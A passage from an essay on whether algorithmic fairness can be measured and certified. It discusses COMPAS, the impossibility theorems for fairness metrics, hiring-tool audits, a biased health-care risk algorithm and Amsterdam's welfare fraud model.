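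Hedden accepts that the example is unrealistic. Rooms have no history of oppression, and being in room B does not affect anyone's coin. But one counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. Hedden also offers a version with real people, whose chances of repaying a loan may reflect past injustice. If someone assigned them to rooms at random, a calibrated method could again fail the other ten metrics without treating anyone unfairly because of their room.

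This argument refutes the claim that equalised odds is part of the definition of fairness. It does not refute a narrower claim about groups with a history of discrimination, but anyone making that claim has to give a moral reason why equal error rates matter for those groups, since one cannot be derived from the statistics alone. Some philosophers have tried to do this by revising equalised odds and defending the new version as a requirement of fair procedure.

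Another difficulty for certifiers is that Hedden assesses whether predictions are fair, while applicants care about whether they get an interview. A fair prediction can contribute to an unfair decision, and Hedden agrees that developers sometimes have good reason to change or abandon a fair algorithm because of its effects on a disadvantaged group.

If Hedden is right, a certifier could no longer fail a tool just because a gap between groups exceeds a tolerance. The certifier could still report the gap and its cause, for example that the tool missed more qualified applicants from one group because more of that group's qualified applicants scored near the cut-off. Finding the cause of each gap would take more work than comparing two percentages.

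### Gaps as evidence of unfairness

People who measure fairness can accept much of this and keep measuring it. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, agrees that unequal errors do not make a tool unfair, but argues that they are a reason to suspect it is.

Hellman's argument starts from how much harm different mistakes do. Airport security staff search many harmless travellers to avoid missing one terrorist. Criminal courts do the reverse, on the principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a jury could convict Black defendants who were probably guilty but needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white ones, that would be discrimination. Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups, because a difference may indicate that a tool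 applies a similar double standard.

In one of her examples, 100 women and 100 men take an exam. Among students who get an A, 75% of the women and 76% of the men are prepared. Among those who get a C, 70% of the women and 72% of the men are unprepared. The grades therefore mean almost the same for both sexes. But 60 of the 66 prepared women get an A, compared with 16 of the 38 prepared men. Among unprepared students, 20 of the 34 women and 5 of the 62 men get an A.

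A certifier who checked only what the grades mean would pass this exam. Hellman thinks such a check concerns belief, or how much confidence to place in a grade, while fairness mostly concerns how people are treated. Hedden's ranking is almost the opposite, with the meaning of a score as the only thing that might be essential. In practice they disagree less, because Hedden allows that a failed metric can be prima facie evidence of unfairness, and Hellman does not regard the exam's figures as proof.

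Hellman explains that error ratios fall short as a measure of fairness because they depend on who is in a group as well as on the standard applied to them. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, one would hope that very few would be convicted, and the ratio of errors would be very different from that for 100 well-founded arrests. A difference in the ratio between groups still gives an assessor two things to look into. The data may be wrong, as when arrest records reflect where the police patrol, or the data may be accurate but reflect an earlier wrong. For example, a parole board that counts childhood abuse against a prisoner, because abused prisoners reoffend more often, makes the victim of one injustice suffer again. Hellman calls this compounding injustice.

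Hellman's measure gives no sign that the hiring tool is unfair, since the tool's false positive rate is half its false negative rate in both groups. But the groups differ if we count people instead of comparing rates. In group A the tool wrongly recommends 5 people and wrongly rejects 10, while in group B it wrongly recommends 8 and wrongly rejects 4. This difference comes from the groups' base rates, and Hellman would advise finding out why those rates are what they are.

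A test can detect some kinds of unfairness even if nobody can define fairness. Paired tests that change only a surname work without a theory of justice, and the regulators who ruled against Facebook did not need one either. On this view, a metric is like a medical screening test, which doctors use without a complete definition of health. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, otherwise a sceptic, accepts metrics as diagnostics that might alert people to discrimination, but not as constraints to satisfy.

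Screening tests also fail some fair tools and pass some unfair ones, as *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* notes of the best-known test. Whether a certificate can rest on such a test depends on how much a pass lowers the chance that a tool is unfair. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 of 100 tools on the market are unfair, and that a test fails 60% of the unfair tools and 20% of the fair ones. It fails 32 tools, of which 18 are unfair, and passes 68, of which 12 are unfair. Failing the test therefore raises the chance that a tool is unfair from 30% to 56%, and passing lowers it to 18%.

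Passing a fairness test is therefore some evidence that a tool is fair, contrary to what the harsher critics suggest, but it is hardly enough to certify the tool. It is weaker evidence if developers adjust their tools to pass, and if unfair tools passed as often as fair ones, it would be no evidence at all. This is another reason to use test data that the developers have never seen, and to run several different tests.

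### Measuring may protect a bad practice

Someone who accepts all these replies may still object that fairness certificates make unjust practices look respectable. Critics point out that people read "fair" as a verdict on a whole practice, such as how a company hires, but the metric covers only the tool and does not assess the tool's purpose. Some practices are unjust however well the tool performs, and a good result then misleads the public and helps the practice survive. To show that measuring fairness does harm overall, critics also have to show that this damage outweighs the discrimination that testing prevents.

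Computer scientists routinely describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything around it, a practice called abstraction. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness belongs to social systems such as employment and criminal justice, and that attributing it to a piece of software is an "abstraction error". Fazelpour and Lipton, in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, similarly hold that justice and fairness cannot be naturally expressed in a framework that deals only with prediction.

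Selbst and colleagues describe five traps that follow from this error. In the framing trap, a developer fails to account for people who help make the decision. A risk tool for courts might come with a guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some percentage, but the guarantee fails if judges follow the tool's advice only some of the time. The portability trap is assuming that a tool that was fair in one setting will be fair in another, as when a hospital chooses nurses with a screening tool built for call centres. The formalism trap is replacing fairness with a formula, even though fairness partly concerns procedure, depends on context and remains open to political dispute.

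The ripple effect trap is failing to consider how people change once the tool arrives. Sentencing has at least seven recognised purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence, and a judge who sees a score for dangerousness every day may start to neglect the purposes that have no score. Finally, the solutionism trap is failing to consider that the best option might be to have no tool.

They also explain how a metric might end a debate too early. Sociologists call it "rhetorical closure" when the people involved declare a problem solved and move on. If developers agree that a system is fair whenever it satisfies a mathematical definition, they have redefined fairness as a problem they can solve.

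Ben Green argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) that a practice can be unjust even if it uses a flawless tool. Green distinguishes formal equality, which judges everyone by the same standard at the moment of decision, from substantive equality, which aims to remove the social hierarchies that put some groups at a disadvantage. A tool that predicted perfectly which defendants would reoffend would satisfy equalised odds and predictive parity, but it would still lead courts to detain a larger share of Black defendants before trial, because discrimination has left more of them in conditions that make crime more likely. Green concludes that the tool would appear fair, but using it would punish Black communities for an injustice they had already suffered.

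Green proposes three steps instead of another metric. Reformers first ask whether a disparity reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes it worse. If so, they look for ways to reduce the disparity or the harm to people who receive an unfavourable decision. The last step is to consider whether an algorithm could help. According to research that Green cites, several American jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for minor and non-violent offences and saw no increase in reoffending.

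For the hiring tool, someone would investigate why only 20 of group B's 100 applicants are qualified. If the reason is that few people in B can afford a training course, the employer could pay for it, or could offer paid trials so that one low score does not end an application. The employer might then use the tool's scores to help decide who to train. Green considers ordinary fairness metrics appropriate if there is no hierarchy behind the disparity and the decision does not create one, so this objection applies to certifying some tools but not others.

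A provider will reply that it sells software and cannot reform the schools. Hedden supports this reply with a comparison to congestion charges, which reduce traffic but cost poorer drivers a larger share of their income. A city can keep the charge simple and help low earners through tax cuts instead. Green and Hedden therefore recommend rather similar remedies outside the algorithm, but they disagree about whether to call the algorithm fair in the meantime. Hedden has the stronger logical case, but a certificate is a public document, and most readers will not distinguish a fair prediction from a just hiring system.

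Narayanan raises a simpler problem, that a hiring tool can pass a bias audit without being any good at choosing people. Suppose the tool picked 40% of each group by lottery. On average, it would recommend 20 of the 50 qualified applicants from A and 8 of the 20 from B, along with 40% of the unqualified applicants in each group. It would satisfy demographic parity and equalised odds and have an impact ratio of 1. It would fail only predictive parity, because half of those chosen from A would be qualified but only a fifth of those from B.

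Many vendors of such hiring tools advertise their bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knew in 2025, no vendor had allowed an independent audit of whether the tools predict job performance. When journalists tested the video interview tool Retorio, the same video received a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. An applicant rejected for lacking a bookshelf has a legitimate complaint even if the tool does this equally to every group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* also covers such non-comparative complaints, but leaves open whether "fairness" is the right word for them.

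Metrics may also favour the company that uses the tool. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Maximilian Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of bias amount to a deviation from profit maximisation. He recommends studying how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between and within groups.

### A test of power

*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, August 2026) turns this criticism into four questions for auditors. It begins with an American health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs when the real concern was their medical needs. An audit that starts after someone has chosen such an objective may certify an unequal policy. Ragnedda and Ruiu call the result "bias laundering", which can happen without anyone intending it. A political choice becomes a technical target, passes a compliance check and is then presented to the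 public with an auditor's authority.

They want auditors to establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits from it, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest a decision. For the hiring tool, the auditor would record who decided that past managers' ratings should define "qualified" and what alternatives they considered. The auditor would also check whether the employer can inspect the model or switch vendors, and whether it saves money by giving applicants more unpaid work. A rejected applicant should be able to see and correct the data, reach a responsible person and get a timely remedy, and the auditor would check this too.

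Much of this is easier to verify than a fairness metric. An auditor can read the vendor's contract, or file a test appeal and time the response. It is much harder to judge whether the objective is legitimate, and recording who chose it is not enough. Ragnedda and Ruiu also want affected communities to influence objectives before deployment. That is difficult in hiring, because nobody knows who the applicants will be, though a union or an equality body could speak for them. Existing impact assessments, procurement reviews and conformity procedures could include these questions without a new regulator.

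The weakest part of the case against measuring fairness is the claim that measurement does more harm than good. Narayanan acknowledges that it is hard to test whether small improvements prevent deeper reform, and gives examples in which concern about bias led to changes. Amazon scrapped a CV screener that was biased against women, and British police altered a risk tool that disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. Ragnedda and Ruiu want their questions to supplement fairness tests.

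If the critics are right about a particular practice, no wording would make a certificate acceptable, and the certifier should refuse to issue one. The scheme would need to publish a list of excluded uses, because a certifier paid to assess a tool has little reason to reject its purpose. For other uses, the certificate could keep its metrics and state that they cover the tool's results, not the employer's decision to use it. It could also name who chose the definition of "qualified", describe any evidence that the scores predict good work, and tell rejected applicants where to appeal.

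## Whether conflicting metrics rule out a shared one

A certificate that keeps its metrics has to specify which ones it uses, and mathematicians have proved that several of the best-known metrics cannot all be satisfied at once. These proofs do not rule out a shared measure of fairness. Their narrower result is easiest to see in the dispute that prompted them.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. American judges use it to help decide who goes free before trial, who enters drug treatment and who goes to prison. In 2016, the newsroom ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) reported in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that the tool's predictions of reoffending were correct about equally often for black and white defendants,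 but that it made very different mistakes about the two groups. The base rates in the table come from *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, which reanalysed the data, and the other figures come from ProPublica.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled lower risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
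| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled higher risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that defendants labeled higher risk reoffended at roughly the same rate in both groups, a property called predictive parity. The last row of the table, from ProPublica's own analysis, largely supports Northpointe's claim.

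Both calculations were right. ProPublica took the people who did not reoffend and counted how many had been labeled high-risk, while Northpointe took the people labeled high-risk and counted how many did reoffend. Northpointe argued that the tool served its customers, mainly judges, well. ProPublica answered that things "look very different" to the defendants. A judge wants to know what a score means, whereas a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a bad one.

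Among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants are more likely than white defendants to be labeled higher-risk. If every such label added a year to a sentence, then by the formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, the black defendants in this group would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than the white defendants.

A flaw in ProPublica's data does not settle the dispute in either side's favor. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the way ProPublica assembled its two-year dataset inflated the overall reoffending rate to 45.1%, and that a simple correction lowers it to 36.2%. The flaw also affects the predictive values, but it hardly changes the error rates on which ProPublica based its charge.

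### Why the metrics conflict

The conflict follows from counting. In a group of N applicants, a share p is qualified, so a hiring tool correctly recommends TPR × p × N people, where TPR is the true positive rate. PPV is the share of recommended people who are qualified, so each correct recommendation comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong recommendations by the (1 − p) × N unqualified applicants gives the false positive rate:

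FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

For group A in the hiring example, this is 1 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.10. For group B, it is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10. Group A has one qualified applicant for every unqualified one, and group B has one for every four. The tool can have equal error rates only because it makes four times as many wrong recommendations per correct one in group B as in group A.

Suppose the provider removes that difference by having the tool recommend only two unqualified people from B instead of eight. The tool now recommends 18 people from B, and 16 of them (89%) are qualified, the same share as in A. The true positive rate is still 80% in both groups. But the false positive rate in B has fallen to 2 in 80, or 2.5%, so an unqualified applicant from A is four times as likely to be recommended as one from B. The tool now fails equalised odds, even though it makes fewer mistakes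 than before.

The same thing happens with COMPAS. The factor p/(1 − p) is 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white ones. Even if Northpointe had equalised PPV and the true positive rate, the false positive rate would have been 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The ratio ProPublica found was 1.9. Raising the cut-off for a high-risk label does not help. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* reports a large imbalance even at the stricter cut-off that some critics of ProPublica preferred.

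Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where p is its base rate. If both error rates are equal across groups, the gap in selection rates must equal the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). For the hiring tool that is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, the difference between the selection rates of 45% and 24%. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, in which case the tool does no better than random selection. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches this result and advises anyone who uses selection rates as a legal test to look at the base rates too.

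If the employer insisted on demographic parity by recommending 45 people from B, at least 25 of them would be unqualified, because B has only 20 qualified applicants. Even if the tool found all 20, only 44% of the people it recommended from B would be qualified, and it would recommend 31% of B's unqualified applicants, compared with 10% of A's. The employer could instead cut A's recommendations to 24, but then at least 26 qualified people from A would miss out.

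### What the theorems state

*Fair prediction with disparate impact*, by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, shows that if base rates differ between groups, a tool that assigns yes-or-no labels and satisfies predictive parity cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Perfect prediction is an exception. A tool that misses some qualified people but never recommends an unqualified one can also be an exception, because its PPV is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group. Few real tools come close to that.

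Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding result for tools that output a probability. They set three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group.
- Qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
- Unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or if the available data allow perfect prediction.

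The hiring example shows why. Let x be the average score of qualified applicants and y the average score of unqualified ones, with each average the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 in group A and 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2 in group B. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so every qualified applicant scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. One of them gives every applicant the same score, which meets all three fairness conditions but doesn't help the employer choose between applicants.

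Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this argument also applies to human decision-makers, so an employer cannot avoid the conflict between metrics by going back to recruiters. Equal base rates do not guarantee that a tool satisfies the metrics either, as Hedden's coin example showed.

The problem is older than machine learning. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026), researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and found that they could not all hold at once. The paper's own theorem adds a different limit, which applies even when base rates are equal. If a tool passes every metric on a finite list, the two groups' data may still differ in a way that another metric would detect.

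The theorem threatens certificates less than it seems to, because it relies on an extremely demanding standard. Matsui Smola and Smola count a list of criteria as certifying fairness only if passing it proves that the groups' data are distributed identically. Applicants from A and B would need the same mix of schools, previous jobs and everything else on a CV. A certificate can report the results of three named tests without meeting that standard. The problem also looked smaller in their experiments than in the theorem. On the COMPAS data, the difference left after only two criteria was too small to measure, although these were mathematically optimal criteria and not the metrics an auditor would normally use.

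### What tolerances change

A certifier can accept approximate equality, but Kleinberg and colleagues proved that their three conditions can nearly hold together only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. How closely a system can meet all three in practice depends on the data.

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found that groups can be brought close to parity on several metrics at once more often than most people had expected. They used five datasets, covering Ukrainian and Portuguese pupils, Taiwanese borrowers, Bangladeshi patients and American households, and formed 32 combinations of a predicted outcome and a protected attribute. For each combination, an optimisation program had to select a fixed share of the people, with 30% of the selections wrong. It also had to keep each group's false positive rate, false negative rate and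 PPV between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. The program met these limits for at least some selection shares in 29 of the 32 combinations, and for every share in 15.

The successes depended heavily on base rates. In the diabetes data, 90% of the women and 45% of the men had the condition being predicted, and the program succeeded only when it selected between 5% and 10% of the patients. Yet one combination with a base-rate gap of just six percentage points failed no matter what share of people was selected, because the outcome was rare in both groups.

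A larger reservation is that the program had access to the true outcomes when it made its selection. It showed that a suitable selection existed, but did not show that anyone could build a tool to find it. Bell and colleagues leave that step to later work. *Embracing Contradiction*, a 2025 position paper, is therefore somewhat premature in arguing that such results show the practical trade-offs to be overstated.

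Greater accuracy can make it easier to meet all three metrics at once. Suppose the hiring tool wrongly recommended two people from A and four from B, instead of five and eight. Its false positive rates would be 4% and 5%, its true positive rates would still be equal, and its PPVs would be 95% and 80%. With B as the reference group, the ratios for all three metrics fall between 0.8 and 1.2. With A as the reference, the ratio of false positive rates is 1.25 and the tool narrowly fails, so a scheme also has to specify the reference group. The tool could pass while recommending 42% of A and 20% of B, because demographic parity is not one of the three metrics.

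In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) adjusted trained models without access to the true outcomes in the test data. They aimed for gaps between groups of no more than five percentage points in selection rates (demographic parity), both error rates and PPV, and came close on all four. Accuracy fell from 68% to 61% on the COMPAS data and from 79% to 69% on American income data. For comparison, 45% of the people in ProPublica's dataset reoffended, so a tool that labelled everybody low risk would be right about 55% of the time. An adjustment that used the true test outcomes did hardly better, so a cleverer method of the same kind would not have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

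In Jiang and Dobriban's adjusted models, the gap between groups also grew on a metric they had not constrained, the share of mistakes among the people a tool rejects or labels low risk. It went from 3 to 15 points on COMPAS and from 8 to 23 points on the income data. When they constrained this metric together with PPV and the true positive rate, they had to loosen the tolerance to ten points. Accuracy on the income data then fell to 57%, and the gap in false positive rates rose from 9 points to 57.

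A European employer also probably could not defend the method legally, because it applies a separate cut-off to each group and changes some decisions at random.

### How to tell whether a tolerance is realistic

A committee can estimate the cost of a set of tolerances before it publishes them. In a result that Matsui Smola and Smola derive for two groups, a yes-or-no tool obeys this limit in each group:

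TPR − FPR ≤ (gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates) / (gap in base rates)

The left side measures how well the tool separates qualified from unqualified people. The hiring tool scores 0.70, which is exactly the limit for its gaps (0.21/0.30). If the scheme allowed gaps of five points in selection rates and five in error rates, no tool could score above 0.33 on these applicants. A tool that selected 80% of the qualified people would then have to select at least 47% of the unqualified ones. With tolerances of ten points each, the limit rises to 0.67, just below the present tool's score. For an employer whose groups differ by only five points in base rate, even the five-point tolerances would impose no limit.

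A pass mark that looks modest can be ruinous for one employer and irrelevant to another. The European draft accepts that no provider can optimise every metric at once, but a provider that sets tolerances without checking base rates may still promise something impossible.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, define an "unfairness budget" as a weighted total of the gaps between groups in calibration and in error rates. They show that if a tool's scores are calibrated over all applicants together, this total equals the tool's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how differently the groups are spread between qualified and unqualified people. Adjustments that preserve this overall calibration do not change the relationship.

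Their version for yes-or-no decisions fits the hiring tool. Group A makes up 71% of the qualified applicants and 38% of the unqualified ones, a difference of 0.33. Multiplying this by the squared error, 0.115, gives a budget of 0.038. The error rates are equal, so all of the budget is currently in the predictive values. A provider could shift some of it to the error rates, but the total cannot shrink while the squared error and the base rates stay the same. In experiments on COMPAS, Elzayn and Goldin found that methods for reducing one gap tended to widen another, and that the total usually grew because the adjusted models were less accurate.

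This gives certifiers a reason to ask about accuracy, which fairness tests often leave out. But the total should not become a score itself, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out, and a tool with two large gaps can still have a small total. Using the total also assumes that the records are correct, so a closer fit to past managers' biased ratings would count as progress.

Base rates can change too. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows, in a theoretical model, that equal error rates and predictive parity can both hold if people change their behavior in response to the rule used to judge them. For instance, more people from B might take a training course if they expected employers to notice it. By the equation above, a tool that wrongly recommends anybody can satisfy both metrics only if the base rates are equal, so these changes in behavior have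 to close the gap between the groups. A certifier could check at each renewal whether this had happened but could not assume it in advance.

### Three ways to agree

No theorem prevents a sector from adopting one metric, and doing so may reduce accuracy only slightly. In Jiang and Dobriban's comparison, a rival method that controlled only selection rates lost one point of accuracy on each dataset, while controlling all four metrics lost seven and ten points. But the gap in PPV on COMPAS roughly doubled, from 7 to 15 points, so the improvement in selection rates would have left the people who rely on the labels worse off.

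To share a measure of fairness, the sector would have to standardise the metric, the decision cut-off and the definition of the groups. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) found that verdicts on the same model changed with each of these.

Specialists disagree about which metric suits which sector. Matsui Smola and Smola suggest that courts may have most reason to equalise error rates, and employers to equalise selection rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* also considers equal selection rates well suited to employment. But if the main harm in hiring is that qualified people are overlooked, it is better to equalise the true positive rate. More mathematics will not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what employers owe applicants.

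Setting tolerances on several metrics would protect against more kinds of harm, and would stop a provider from narrowing one gap by widening another that nobody checks. This works best where base rates are similar between groups and the tools are accurate. In other cases, a scheme could set a firm limit on one metric and require providers to publish their results on the others without a pass mark.

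The people affected could also choose the metric, but studies of public preferences have had mixed results. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava (2019) inferred each participant's idea of fairness from a short series of choices. Demographic parity matched those choices best in two scenarios, even when participants had the more complicated definitions explained to them. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), by contrast, participants favoured equal accuracy when the groups performed equally well or when they had no information about performance. Otherwise, their judgements depended on the size of the disparity and what they thought had caused it.

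Studies of credit decisions found even less agreement. *I think this is fair* (2025) analysed the choices of 26 people who had focused on fair outcomes. They chose metrics and thresholds separately for each characteristic they wanted to protect, and only six used the same metric or combination of metrics for every characteristic. The same participant might want equal rates for one characteristic and identical treatment of similar individuals for another.

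*EARN Fairness* (2024) had 18 people with no background in AI negotiate over fairness metrics for a credit-rating system. They first stated their own preferences, then tried to agree in three groups of six. No metric was the overall favourite, and participants gave good reasons for different ones. The groups usually compromised by combining several metrics.

These studies are small, and none shows that the public already shares a metric. They do suggest that ordinary people can understand the options and bargain over them. Participants usually compromise by combining metrics, but a combination that satisfies everyone may be one that no useful tool can meet. An organiser should therefore show participants how each combination would affect actual applicants, including how many qualified people it would exclude, before they settle on one.

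When base rates differ between groups, no tool that makes ordinary mistakes can satisfy every fairness metric exactly. This makes it impossible to please all the parties to a dispute like the one over COMPAS, but a community can still adopt one metric and accept its drawbacks. If the courts in Broward County had chosen equal error rates before they bought the tool, COMPAS would have failed that test, even though Northpointe's calculation was correct. Anyone who objected that the courts had chosen the wrong metric would need a moral argument, since the theorems do not show which metric is right.

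## Whether a passed test shows fair treatment in use

Even if employers, unions and regulators had that moral argument and agreed on one metric for hiring tools, a certifier would still have to calculate it from a particular set of applicants, over particular months, using some record of who was qualified. The certificate is useful only if the result also holds for the people the tool later assesses. The result can fail to hold for several unrelated reasons, only some of which a more careful certifier could fix.

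### Averages that hide individual jobs

Imagine a vendor that screens for two jobs, each with 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B.

| | Recommended from A | Recommended from B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Job 2 | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both jobs together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

A certifier who pools the two jobs finds perfect equality, although each job clearly fails the four-fifths rule. An applicant's chances depend on the selection rate for the specific job, not the pooled rate. If one job is in finance and the other in a warehouse, the tool is steering the groups into different kinds of work. Sarah Bana, who helped lead the largest study of such a tool, told Dunham that the researchers found roughly this pattern (*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, 2026).

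*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines hiring assessments from the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and the vendor's models compare each applicant's play with that of at least 50 people who already do the job. The researchers obtained records of 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people sent to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

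Across all positions combined, the tool recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is therefore 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The company's own researchers had published a similar result. Bommasani and colleagues then applied the rule to each position separately, counting a failure only if the gap was also statistically significant after a correction for running hundreds of tests. For Black applicants, 82 of the 772 positions with enough data failed (10.62%). For Asian applicants, 5.32% of 883 positions failed.

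The failing positions were popular, receiving 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants. If the tool had recommended these applicants as often as the most successful group at each position, it would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants.

These gaps appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model it builds. In an earlier study that the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. It is unclear why that was not enough, but one possible reason is that applicants for a given job differ from the people whose data pymetrics used for its checks.

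These results don't prove illegal discrimination. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell which applicants would have done the job well, or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employer equally well. They also studied only one vendor, and results from its games may differ from those of software that reads CVs. But a certificate based on the pooled ratio would have covered dozens of positions that fail the same test when checked individually.

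Better testing can fix most of this problem. Bommasani and colleagues advise regulators and auditors to calculate impact ratios for each position, and note that New York City's official example for its audit law appears to combine all the data. But testing each position separately shrinks the samples, so chance differences become as much of a problem as they are for small employers. A certifier who tests this way will therefore be unable to reach a verdict on many positions, and should list those as untested instead of passing them.

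When many employers use the same vendor, the same applicants can be rejected repeatedly, and testing each position would still miss this. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation at all. If the ten decisions were unrelated, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, only about one applicant in 6,000 would be rejected for all ten. Applicants can play the games only once every 330 days, so different employers use the same set of results. Some applicants may have been unsuited to all ten jobs. But when the researchers had 939 applicants scored by 495 of the vendor's models, even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52. Every tool could pass its group comparisons while the same individuals were rejected each time, and a certifier could detect this only by examining the vendor's records across all its clients.

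### A tool that predicts the wrong thing

A certifier can test every position separately and still compare the tool's output with the wrong outcome. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. At the hospital they worked with, a risk score in the top 3% put a patient forward automatically, and a score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider the extra care.

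The tool did not use race, and it was well calibrated. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care for Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 a year, and care for White patients $34,059. Calibration is the one metric that Hedden thought fairness might require, so even a certifier persuaded by the coin example could have passed this tool.

However, the programme was for people with complex health needs, and the manufacturer had trained the tool to predict cost. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that this is partly because poorer patients find it harder to get to a doctor, and partly because of how doctors and Black patients interact. A tool that predicted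 cost accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were. On the same metric, the tool passed when the researchers compared its scores with cost and failed when they compared them with illness.

The study's best-known figure, a rise in Black patients' share of those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. No retrained model produced the increase, although Ragnedda and Ruiu present it as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. When Obermeyer and colleagues did train new models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted cost and 26.7% if it predicted active chronic conditions. Changing what the model predicted therefore nearly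 doubled their share, a smaller increase than in the simulation.

Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

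Better testing found this fault only because the researchers had diagnoses and laboratory results to compare with the scores. Repeating the cost test on ten times as many patients would have produced the same reassuring result. Employers rarely have equivalent data. If the hiring tool learned from managers' past ratings, a certifier would want to recalculate the metric with a second measure of good work, such as output or a blind-graded task. Even a good second measure would cover only the people the employer hired, because those it rejected never got to show how well they would have worked. Without a second measure, a certificate could honestly claim only that the tool predicts managers' opinions equally well for each group.

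### Amsterdam's welfare model

A tool with a sensible target and a respectable test result can still behave differently in use. Amsterdam found this with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and they find no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigate. The city wanted fewer and better-targeted investigations, without bias against vulnerable groups.

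Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is a newsroom's technical analysis of the project, based on code and results the city disclosed. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. People can inspect how this type of model reaches its results. It learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could also learn the habits of the caseworkers who started them.

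The city chose its metric by considering the harm, much as the European draft on bias would ask a provider to do. It wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly, so it compared each group's false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. For its first test, the city ran the model on about a year of real applications and had experts re-examine the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

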